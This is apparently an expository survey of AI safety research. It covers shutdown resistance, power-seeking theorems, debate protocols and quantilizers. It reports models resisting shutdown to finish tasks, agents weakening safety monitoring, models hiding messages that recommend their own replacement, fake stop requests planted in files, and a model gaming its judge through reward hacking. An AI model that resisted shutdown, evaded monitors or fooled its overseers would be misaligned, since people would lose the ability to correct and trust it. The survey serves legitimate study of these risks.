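When a check finds a failure, the original version may be a better starting point for repairs than the latest one. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) found that editing an agent's initial program led to better recovery than editing the failed version, though the advantage varied with which system did the editing.

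Human correction could prevent the deterioration that Tětek and colleagues describe, though they left it out of their model. It works only if later versions of the agent still accept it. Hudson calls a goal "recursively corrigible" if it makes an agent accept correction and gives the agent an incentive to create only agents whose goals have the same property. But a 0.01-optimal agent with such a goal may still create an agent that will resist correction after step 917, if doing so lowers discounted utility by only 0.0099.

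People still play a large part in building AI systems, though that part is shrinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, while people still chose the goals and judged which results to trust. Claude also reviews proposed changes to the code. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

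## Whether imperfect agents still resist being switched off

The theorem that most goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown applies only to optimal agents, and no real agent is optimal. However, a later theorem shows that many agents that choose badly also tend to avoid shutdown. Both theorems count how many goals favour survival. Neither shows which goals training produces or how wide an agent's margin is, so researchers have also tested how language models respond to shutdown.

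### Why most goals favour staying on

Turner and colleagues fixed an environment, left the agent's reward function open, and asked what an optimal agent would do under most reward functions. They defined the power of a state s as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent cannot change it. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that is off stays in one state forever, so its power is 0.5. If it can choose between two states to stay in, its power is 0.67, the average of the larger of two random rewards. With nine such states, its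 power is 0.9.

The proof about shutdown works by swapping rewards. Suppose a reward function makes "off" the best state to end up in. Swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for another state where the agent could stay makes that other state the best. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has at least one counterpart that favours staying on, and usually many, because an agent that stays on can end up in many different states. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who avoids a nearby ghost can still reach thousands of final positions, while a player who runs into it can reach only one.

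This result applies to agents that maximise average reward over an endless run. A temporary loss does not change that average, so these agents would accept any temporary loss to stay on, but agents that discount the future may not. Suppose shutdown is worth 0.5 per step, while resisting yields nothing for ten steps and 0.6 per step after that. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, resisting is worth 54.3 in total and shutdown 50, so the agent resists. With γ = 0.9, resisting is worth 2.1 and shutdown 5, so it accepts shutdown. Turner and colleagues also constructed an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

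### Agents that choose badly

Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. They treat an agent's way of choosing as a function of some setting, such as its utility function, and compare two sets of outcomes, A and B. The agent is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement of the setting always turns a tendency to choose A into a tendency to choose B. If n different rearrangements do this, and no two of them ever lead to the same new setting, then

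number of settings that favour B ≥ n × number of settings that favour A,

where both numbers cover all the rearrangements of one original setting. If an optimal agent has 500 times as many outcomes open to it when it stays on, at least 500 reward functions favour staying on for each one that favours shutdown.

Their main example is a simplified Pac-Man with three possible endings. The player can run into the ghost and die, or avoid it and finish with either a cherry or an apple. The three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned in six ways. Death is worth 10 in two of these arrangements, 5 in another two and 0 in the last two. The table shows how often different agents survive, including a satisficer that picks at random among all endings worth at least 3:

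| Utility of death | Maximiser | Noisily rational, temperature 1 | Noisily rational, temperature 20 | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.7% | 58% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 99.3% | 67% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | Nearly 100% | 75% | 100% |

The maximiser survives in four of the six arrangements, and a little noise hardly changes this. The satisficer favours survival in two arrangements and is undecided in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli overstate the satisficer's result in a caption that describes all their example agents as strictly favouring survival in two thirds of the arrangements. Their theorem still holds, because it requires only that enough arrangements favour survival compared with those that favour death, and the satisficer never favours death. They proved the same tendency for any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, including one that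 tries to minimise utility.

Averaged over the six arrangements, every agent in the table survives exactly two thirds of the time. An agent that picked one of the three outcomes at random would survive just as often, since two of them involve survival. The tendency to survive therefore comes from the number of outcomes that require survival, and it would exist without any skill or wish to survive. Noise does not remove this tendency, since at temperature 20 the agent is more likely to survive than to die even when death is the best outcome.

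All these agents choose an ending and then reach it without fail. Turner and Tadepalli point out that driving to a random destination is different from turning the steering wheel at random. Real agents also make mistakes along the way, which can keep them from surviving. If avoiding the ghost takes ten correct moves and the player gets each one right 90 percent of the time, the player survives only 35 percent of the time, whatever the goal.

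Turner and Tadepalli also use this to explain why weak agents do not seem to seek power. In the difficult video game Montezuma's Revenge, a learning program called DQN never finds its way out of the first room, so no reward for treasure in other rooms can make it leave. Programs that explore better can learn to leave, and will do so for many different rewards. Turner and Tadepalli wrote in 2022 that existing agents could not learn the complex actions that real resistance would require, and they expected better training methods to make agents more retargetable. Limited ability is a weaker safeguard in agents that can complete software tasks lasting a day or more.

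### Which goals will agents actually have?

The theorems rely on counting goals, but developers do not choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues conceded that some reward functions are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good one. In the Pac-Man example, suppose each of the two arrangements that favour death is ten times as likely to result from training as each of the other four. A maximiser then survives only 17 percent of the time (4 in 24). Turner and colleagues still argued that it may be hard to specify a goal that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

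Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to connect the count to training. As Thorstad explains, they assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in its training situations. Training then places no limits on the rewards in new situations, so the swapping argument applies there and the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because, by the same reasoning, someone who had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be as likely as not to steal an unattended albino snake. Modern AI systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. This is a strong objection to assuming equal likelihood, but it does not establish what the likelihoods are. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests, and that including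 more would improve safety.

An agent also might not adopt its reward as its goal. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes an agent's behaviour during training but does not ensure that the agent will try to maximise reward in new situations. They speculate that different rewards would still train different goals into a capable agent, which would make the training process retargetable even if those goals did not match the rewards.

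Other critics question the step from "useful for most goals" to "likely to happen". Thorstad, who cites the philosopher Gallow as one of these critics, points out that an agent may have several goals at once. Staying on might serve one goal but go against another, such as respecting people's wishes.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals contains "at least an element of truth". The claim may not help much with prediction, however, because we cannot always tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing its goals. Tarsney considers it more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that neither the power-seeking theorems nor the informal arguments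 support a claim strong enough to show that AI threatens human existence.

The count also does not measure how much an agent would give up to survive. If avoiding the ghost lowered the player's utility by 6, survival would be the best choice in only two of the six Pac-Man arrangements. When survival is only slightly better than the alternative, an imperfect agent may not choose it. The hopeful inference therefore fails as a general argument, but the theorems do not predict what any particular system will do.

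### Unfinished tasks and unclear instructions

In the best-known experiment on shutdown, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the researchers told each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down, which would keep it from finishing the task. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

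The models initially had no instruction to accept shutdown. When the researchers added one, resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. That model's resistance was still 67 percent when the instruction made clear that shutdown mattered more than the task. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2 percent.

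Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined whether the models had misunderstood what people wanted. The researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which shutdown would prevent the model from submitting its answers. They applied a stricter standard, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save work or submit answers early.

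| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown has priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown requested after the task is finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs each. The instruction about priority also told the models how to comply, because Gemini sometimes did nothing, believing that this was how to accept shutdown. When Gemini did not comply, its written reasoning mentioned the need to finish its task or save its progress. In 33 percent of failures without an instruction about shutdown, and 89 percent of the much rarer failures with one, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was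 part of the puzzle.

Google DeepMind concluded that conflicting instructions explain the models' resistance to shutdown better than a drive to survive. A commenter replied that the models were still reasoning as the theory predicts, recognising that shutdown would prevent them from reaching a goal. On this view, clear instructions merely outweighed that reasoning, and developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful action that might help a model reach its goal. One of the researchers answered that resisting shutdown to finish an assigned task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment is evidence only of the first.

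The two sides disagree more about what the models' behavior implies than about what the models did. If agents resist being switched off because their work is unfinished, people can expect resistance wherever an agent has a task and nobody has clearly said that allowing shutdown takes priority over finishing it, which could be a common situation.

If we assume that Gemini is noisily rational, we can express the effect of the instructions as a margin between complying and not complying. Compliance of 7 percent means that not complying was better by about 2.6 times the temperature. With the first instruction, complying was better by about 1.7 times the temperature. With the clearest instruction, there were no failures in 1,000 runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, so complying was probably better by at least 5.8 times the temperature.

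This also shows why the threat to wipe the model was a weak test. If the margin was 8 times the temperature, a threat that reduced it to 7 would raise the failure rate only from 0.03 to 0.09 percent, a difference that would probably not be detectable in 1,000 runs. The threat's effect would have been much easier to detect with the weaker instruction, where the same reduction would lower compliance from 84 to 66 percent. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not rule out a mild preference for survival.

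### Stopping in the middle of ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested models in more varied situations. They took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one off, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to continue from there. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with AI.

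The request took six forms, including a direct order to stop, an emergency in another system, and a warning that the budget was nearly used up. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator. Seven models, 50 recordings from each of the three sources, six requests and ten positions made 63,000 tests.

Overall, the models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests in which the models had no way of checking the request. In another experiment without signatures, they hid a fake request in files or data that the model read during its task, so that the correct response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench were:

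| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check available | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

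Without a signature check, an agent that readily obeys genuine requests to stop is also more likely to obey fake ones. Qwen often ignored genuine requests but never obeyed a fake one, while Gemini usually obeyed both. An agent may be right to ignore an unverified message. Suppose ignoring a genuine request loses 10, stopping for a fake one loses 5, and the agent thinks the request has a 40 percent chance of being genuine. Stopping is then better by only 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1, and a noisily rational agent at temperature 1 carries on 27 percent of the time. If the agent can confirm that the request is genuine, the margin rises to 10 and it almost never carries on.

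Doubt about whether the request was genuine cannot explain every failure. The model had already checked the signature and found it valid in 61 percent of failures on SWE-chat, 25 percent on SWE-bench and 11 percent on Terminal-Bench. Models failed to obey a request they had verified as genuine in between 0.2 and 0.9 percent of all tests.

A separate AI system sorted the failures by the reason the model gave. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (39 percent), followed by the importance of the task (22 percent). On SWE-bench, the model gave no reason in more than half of the failures, and in 14 percent the reason was that the work was nearly finished. Some failures were plainly mistakes. In 18.5 percent of the failures on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. In one case, Kimi was ordered to stop because the budget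 was low and took this as a reason to finish quickly.

The timing of the request also mattered, though its effect differed between models. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's failure rate fell from 21.6 percent when the request came near the start of the recording to 2.9 percent when it came near the end, mainly because Qwen questioned fewer requests. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6 to 6.1 percent as the work progressed. Across all models on SWE-bench, claims that the task was nearly finished also became more common towards the end.

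These rates are far lower than those for the maths problems, but the tests measure something narrower. Biyani and colleagues recorded how models responded after a request arrived, and gave them no chance to prevent the request. They also tested models only on tasks that people had assigned. An agent that had learned a harmful goal in training might resist more. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. AI judges gave the benchmark conversations an average score of at least 0.95 for looking like a test, where 1 means certainty. SWE-chat conversations scored 0.79, about the same as real ones.

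### Telling a mistake from an aim

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring and said, according to ABC News, that it had no satisfying explanation. A single incident rarely reveals whether an agent misunderstood something or was pursuing a goal of its own. Researchers can learn more by changing one part of the situation at a time:

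| Change | If the agent is making a mistake | If the agent has an aim |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the request but keep its meaning | Behaviour may change a lot | Behaviour stays about the same |
| State clearly that stopping comes first | Resistance largely disappears | Resistance continues, unless the instruction outweighs the aim |
| Make resistance useless | Little change | Resistance falls |
| Raise what the agent would lose by stopping | Little change | Resistance rises |

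By these standards, Gemini's behaviour was mixed. It depended heavily on how clear the instructions were, which suggests that Gemini misunderstood them. But Gemini also complied whenever its task was already finished, as one would expect if it was trying to finish the task.

Noise makes such comparisons less clear-cut. Suppose a noisily rational agent at temperature 1 gains 3 if it avoids shutdown and loses 1 whenever it tries, whether or not it succeeds. If an attempt always works, the agent tries 88 percent of the time. If an attempt works one time in ten, it tries 33 percent of the time, and if an attempt can never work, it still tries 27 percent of the time. A useless attempt therefore does not prove that the agent has no aim. The evidence for an aim is how the rate of attempts changes with their chance of success.

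Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used this approach on a large scale in *Propensity Inference*. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users would not want, such as hiding a message that recommended replacing the model. They varied 12 factors independently and collected 628,653 responses from 23 models. Six factors were "strategic" because they affected what a goal-driven agent would gain from misbehaving. These included a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goals and people's, and whether the misbehavior would succeed. The other six included general instructions, the date and the amount of irrelevant text.

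They estimated the effect of each factor with the formula

probability of misbehaviour = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − c₂ − … − c₁₂)),

where b is a baseline and each c is the effect of one factor. This has the same form as the formula for a noisily rational agent choosing between two options. If a model were such an agent, each c would show how far a factor shifts the margin, measured in units of the temperature. The formula fits the data in the same way whether or not the model has any aims, so a good fit does not show that it does.

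Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of the behaviour, and the strategic share did not clearly rise or fall in more capable models. Giving a model a goal, or creating a conflict between its goal and people's, multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5. For a model that misbehaved 10 percent of the time, this would raise the rate to about 14 percent. These two factors also had the most consistent effects. Where they had a clear effect in a given model and workplace, it was in the expected direction 92 percent of the time. Threats to the model had less consistent effects.

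Whether the action would work made little difference to what the models did. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly guided by consequences and may have responded more to prominent features of the story. But they had described this factor less prominently than the threats and goal conflicts, and they did not check whether the models had understood it.

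Even the effect of goal conflict has a harmless explanation in some cases. Recent Claude models reacted strongly to it when a user asked for an urgent email, often failing to send the email because they first asked the user for clarification, which is a reasonable response to a conflict. In its summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the UK AI Security Institute, where most of the researchers work, describes earlier incidents as partly indicative of "genuine misalignment". The paper is more cautious and says that the results are not direct evidence about the models' underlying aims.

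The way researchers find misbehaviour can also mislead them. Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost none in their first tests and had to revise the scenarios until it appeared. If researchers adjust a scenario that includes a threat until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because they chose the scenario for its unusually high rate of misbehaviour. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on random combinations of factors and models.

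A model's written reasoning can suggest what to test next, though it does not always reveal the real cause of its behaviour. *Model Incrimination* describes how researchers can read this reasoning for possible explanations, then change the environment to test them. In six test environments, they found that Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts because it tended to prefer less effort, but they could not confidently establish whether it believed it was going against the user's wishes. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that DeepSeek R1 deceived people in one test to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had invented for it.

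Changing a test may also alter more than the researchers intend. For example, a threat to replace a model adds dramatic text as well as a reason to resist. *how to design environments for understanding model motives* lists conflicting instructions and unintended hints among the flaws that can make an ordinary response look like evidence of a motive. For this reason, *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between several independent experiments.

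A weak aim may go undetected in all these tests. The agent described earlier disables its off switch 52.5 percent of the time. Researchers trying to distinguish it from an agent with no preference would need about 3,200 trials of each before the expected difference was twice its standard error.

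## Debate between AI systems that cannot play optimally

All these tests rely on people being able to tell whether an AI system behaved well. For work too complicated to judge directly, Irving and colleagues proposed using a second AI system to help. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which said the most true and useful things. Because one system's win is the other's loss, each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Developers would train the systems by having them debate each other. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

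### Finding one false step

A debate can be short even when the full argument is enormous, because it follows only one line of the argument. Suppose one debater, the proponent, claims that there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172. The proponent must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and says 97 in the lower half and 76 in the upper. The upper half actually has 75, so the other debater, the challenger, picks that half. The proponent must then split it and give a count for each part, and the debate continues in this way. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong in every round. After ten rounds only one number is left, say 1,001, which the proponent has had to call prime. The judge checks only that number and finds that it equals 7 × 11 × 13. If the proponent had said 172 and answered honestly throughout, the challenger would have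 had no false count to pick.

Doubling the range adds only one round, so a judge could settle a dispute about how many primes lie below 2^1000 in a thousand rounds. But the challenger must know in every round which half of the range has been miscounted, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2^500 steps. Their theorem, which covers every question in PSPACE, avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

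### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on games in which people debated physics questions. The researchers had already found remedies for several tricks. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning helped. They countered it with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a separate copy of the debater that does not know which part of the argument is in dispute. If the debater has changed its story, the two copies contradict each other. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cross-examination extends the guarantee for unlimited debaters from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of even harder problems.

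They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports its answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument almost certainly contains a false step, but the debater that built it doesn't know where.

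For example, a fast test can show that a large number has factors without revealing them. A liar might still claim that the number has none, arguing that there are none below some value X and none above it. The challenger knows that one of these statements is false, but identifying the false one in every round would require factoring the number, and no efficient method for doing so is publicly known. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to reject this particular argument. However, they believed that for every physics question they had studied, someone could construct an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one.

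Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one is wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. In each of ten rounds, the challenger has to guess which half of the remaining steps contains the mistake, so its chance of finding the mistake is 1 in 1,024. It can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest challenger could say the same about a correct argument.

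If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a proponent can expect to earn 1 with a correct argument and 0.999 with this false one. An optimal proponent would still be honest for the extra 0.001, but a noisily rational one at temperature 0.1 would choose the false argument 49.8 percent of the time.

The judge could check steps at random, but would have to check about 973 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding the mistake. Random checks work much better if the conclusion fails only when many steps are wrong. If it fails only when at least a tenth of them are wrong, 30 checks would find a mistake about 96 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate between limited debaters can justify trust only in arguments that are small enough or robust enough for such a search. They believed many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

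### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the guessing by making the proponent write out every step. The challenger repeats the work and points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. In the prime example, the proponent would label each of the 1,024 numbers as prime or not, and the challenger would test them one by one until it reached 1,001. They prove that the honest side can win with little more computation than the task requires, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

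People do not always agree, so a second version of the method uses probabilities. Suppose the proponent reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaves out one study, and predicts that 75 percent of people would find a clear flaw in that study. If the challenger disputes the prediction, the judge asks a sample of people, and the proponent wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

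Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore limits how sensitive the conclusion may be, using a number K:

change in the probability of the conclusion ≤ K × largest change in the probability of any one judgement.

The honest side then wins at least 60 percent of debates, and taking the majority result of 101 debates would raise this to about 98 percent. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 32 for an argument of 1,000 steps. But if every step in such an argument has to be right, K can be close to 1,000. The constants in the proof are also far too large for practical use. Even with K = 1, the published procedure requires about 20 million judgements of a single disputed step.

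A more basic limitation is that people must be able to check every step the proponent writes. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach its answer through a short internal computation that becomes impossibly long when the system has to spell out each step for a person. The debaters can then explore only part of the argument, so hidden flaws become a problem again.

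### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to splitting the argument but no longer required the challenger to find the flaw. They call the proponent the prover and the challenger the estimator. Each round has three steps:

1. The prover splits the current claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely the subclaims are to be true.
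3. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.

The prover gains if it is right about the direction of the error and loses if it is wrong. In most rounds, the protocol measures the error by checking whether the estimator's new probabilities fit its earlier ones. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the new probabilities.

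Suppose a false conclusion depends on 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and again neither side knows which. The prover splits the argument into ten parts, one of those parts into ten smaller parts, and one of those into ten single steps. The estimator says the conclusion is false, but gives each of the first ten parts a 90 percent chance of being correct, each of the next ten 99 percent, and each single step 99.9 percent. A person then checks one step, chosen by the prover. If the prover has said that 99.9 percent was too low, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other. Its average gain is zero, whereas in the original game it would have won almost every time.

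The paper proves that for any prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. This estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That term is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof's procedure for building the estimator uses the correct answers, so it isn't a practical method.

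A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against a true conclusion. If all 1,000 steps are right and the conclusion needs every one of them, the estimator can still claim that one is wrong and give the same probabilities. Its error at the last step is only 0.001, so the honest prover gains almost nothing by exposing it. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, at every split,

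chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one subclaim changes.

A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10. If the conclusion is instead that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. In that case ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

If the argument is stable and the prover can answer every subclaim, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of rounds. A prover that always gives the wrong answer earns almost nothing. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the honest prover's margin is 1/256, or about 0.004, so training must come very close to optimal play. To guarantee correct answers to more than 95 percent of questions, the theorem requires that neither debater could gain more than about 0.00004 by changing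 its strategy. With ρ = 10, the limit falls to 0.000001.

The protocol rejects a true conclusion if the prover has only an unstable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a loss of usefulness rather than safety, because an honest estimator can still defeat false arguments. The results hold on average over many questions, so the judge may be wrong about any particular one. Three of the researchers corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

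Both repairs restate the original guarantee for debaters with limited computing power, but they add conditions:

| Protocol | Computation the honest side needs | Questions it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unlimited | Any in PSPACE | Both sides play optimally |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Little more than the task itself, if K is small | Those with a full argument that people could check step by step | The debaters can write out the argument and predict human judgements accurately |
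| Prover-estimator debate | More than a dishonest prover uses, by a limited factor | Those with a stable argument whose subclaims the prover can answer | Few subclaims per round, and training that comes very close to optimal play |

The guarantee also depends on what the debaters try to achieve. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) considers debaters that minimise their worst-case losses. In the worst case, the responding debater loses every round whatever it does, so all its strategies count as optimal and it has no reason to choose a good one. The results are better if debaters instead minimise regret, which is how much worse they do than if they had used the best available strategy.

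### Experiments with real models

Most experiments use a few short exchanges instead of a search through a long argument, so they do not test these theorems directly. They do show whether debate between imperfect models helps a weaker judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer and played the critic, and the weaker one judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer argues alone, and measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs, though one of these gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Debate made no significant difference in the other two pairs.

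In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers. The judges also checked answers less often once they could read a critic's view. For one judge, the share of correct verdicts it had checked fell from 67–82 percent to 16–31 percent. Where debate did help, almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing. The gains therefore provide little evidence for the long exchanges the theory relies on.

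Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others, which compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI system, but all four games worked less well as the system grew stronger.

Training can make debaters better at both finding flaws and fooling the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model's verdicts as the only reward. Without a critic, the Gemini model learned to write comments as if the judge had written them, and by 60 percent of the way through training it did so in nearly every answer. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. When the researchers trained a critic alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Accuracy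 reached 77.3 percent when the reward was based on the correct answers instead.

This result required limiting the length of the critic's statements. Without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which the judge found persuasive. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also trained a critic with access to the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn to convince the judge. This is evidence against assuming that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, at least when the judge is weak.

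In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and people chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of these judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, still only a little better than guessing. Consultancy produced no improvement. When the judges voted in groups, with weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

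## Agents designed to stop short of optimal

The debate protocols need training that gets close to optimal play. Other designers deliberately keep an agent away from the optimum, because they expect its goal to be wrong in places. A goal may match what people want fairly well for ordinary actions, but an agent that searches for the highest score tends to find actions whose scores are most inflated. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once someone uses it as a target.

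### Good enough can still be extreme

Simon's satisficing agent accepts any option that meets a preset standard. Arbital's *Mild optimization* considers an AI system whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A maximiser would not stop at one pink car, because turning all reachable matter into pink cars would make it very slightly more certain that at least one was pink. A satisficer that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 could paint one car and stop.

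However, the agent could turn all reachable matter into pink cars, since that plan also meets the threshold. The threshold rules out plans that achieve too little, but not plans that do enormous damage. The agent's choice among acceptable plans may depend only on the order in which it considers them.

Building a maximiser is often acceptable to a satisficer too. Yudkowsky points out in *Reflective stability* that a satisficer would approve of building another satisficer, but may also approve of building a maximiser because it expects the result to be good enough. Sometimes only a maximiser meets the threshold. For example, a delivery robot might have to average at least 18 parcels a day. On half of all days, bad roads limit it to 14. On the other days it could deliver 22, but as a satisficer it stops at 18, so it averages 16 and misses its target. If it rewrites itself as a maximiser, it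 averages 18.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) proposes using the freedom that a threshold leaves to make agents safer. Designers give the agent a target range for several measures at once, such as parcels delivered and energy used. The algorithm guarantees that the expected totals fall within the range, and it can then choose among the remaining actions using safety criteria that favour cautious behaviour. These criteria are rules of thumb, so they do not guarantee safety.

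### Quantilizers

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor proposed a design that limits which actions an agent is likely to choose. The agent, called a quantilizer, starts with a base distribution that gives each action a probability, which might be the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that considers only actions the base distribution could produce.

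MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer that could reduce cancer rates by making people die of something else first. If this plan is very improbable under the base distribution, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, even if a badly specified goal ranks it highly.

The safety guarantee follows from one fact. Restricting the choice to the best fraction q multiplies an action's base probability by at most 1/q:

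probability that the quantilizer takes an action ≤ base probability of the action / q.

Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability multiplied by the harm it does. If no action's harm is negative, each term in this sum is at most 1/q times as large as it would be under the base, and therefore

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base.

If one base action in 100,000 is catastrophic and q = 0.01, the risk is at most one in 1,000 per choice. It reaches that limit only if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1 percent.

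The proof does not depend on how the agent ranks its actions, so the limit holds even if the agent's utility function is completely wrong, and however small the margin is between a safe action and a catastrophic one. The limit also applies to building a maximiser, so a quantilizer will rarely build one if the base rarely does.

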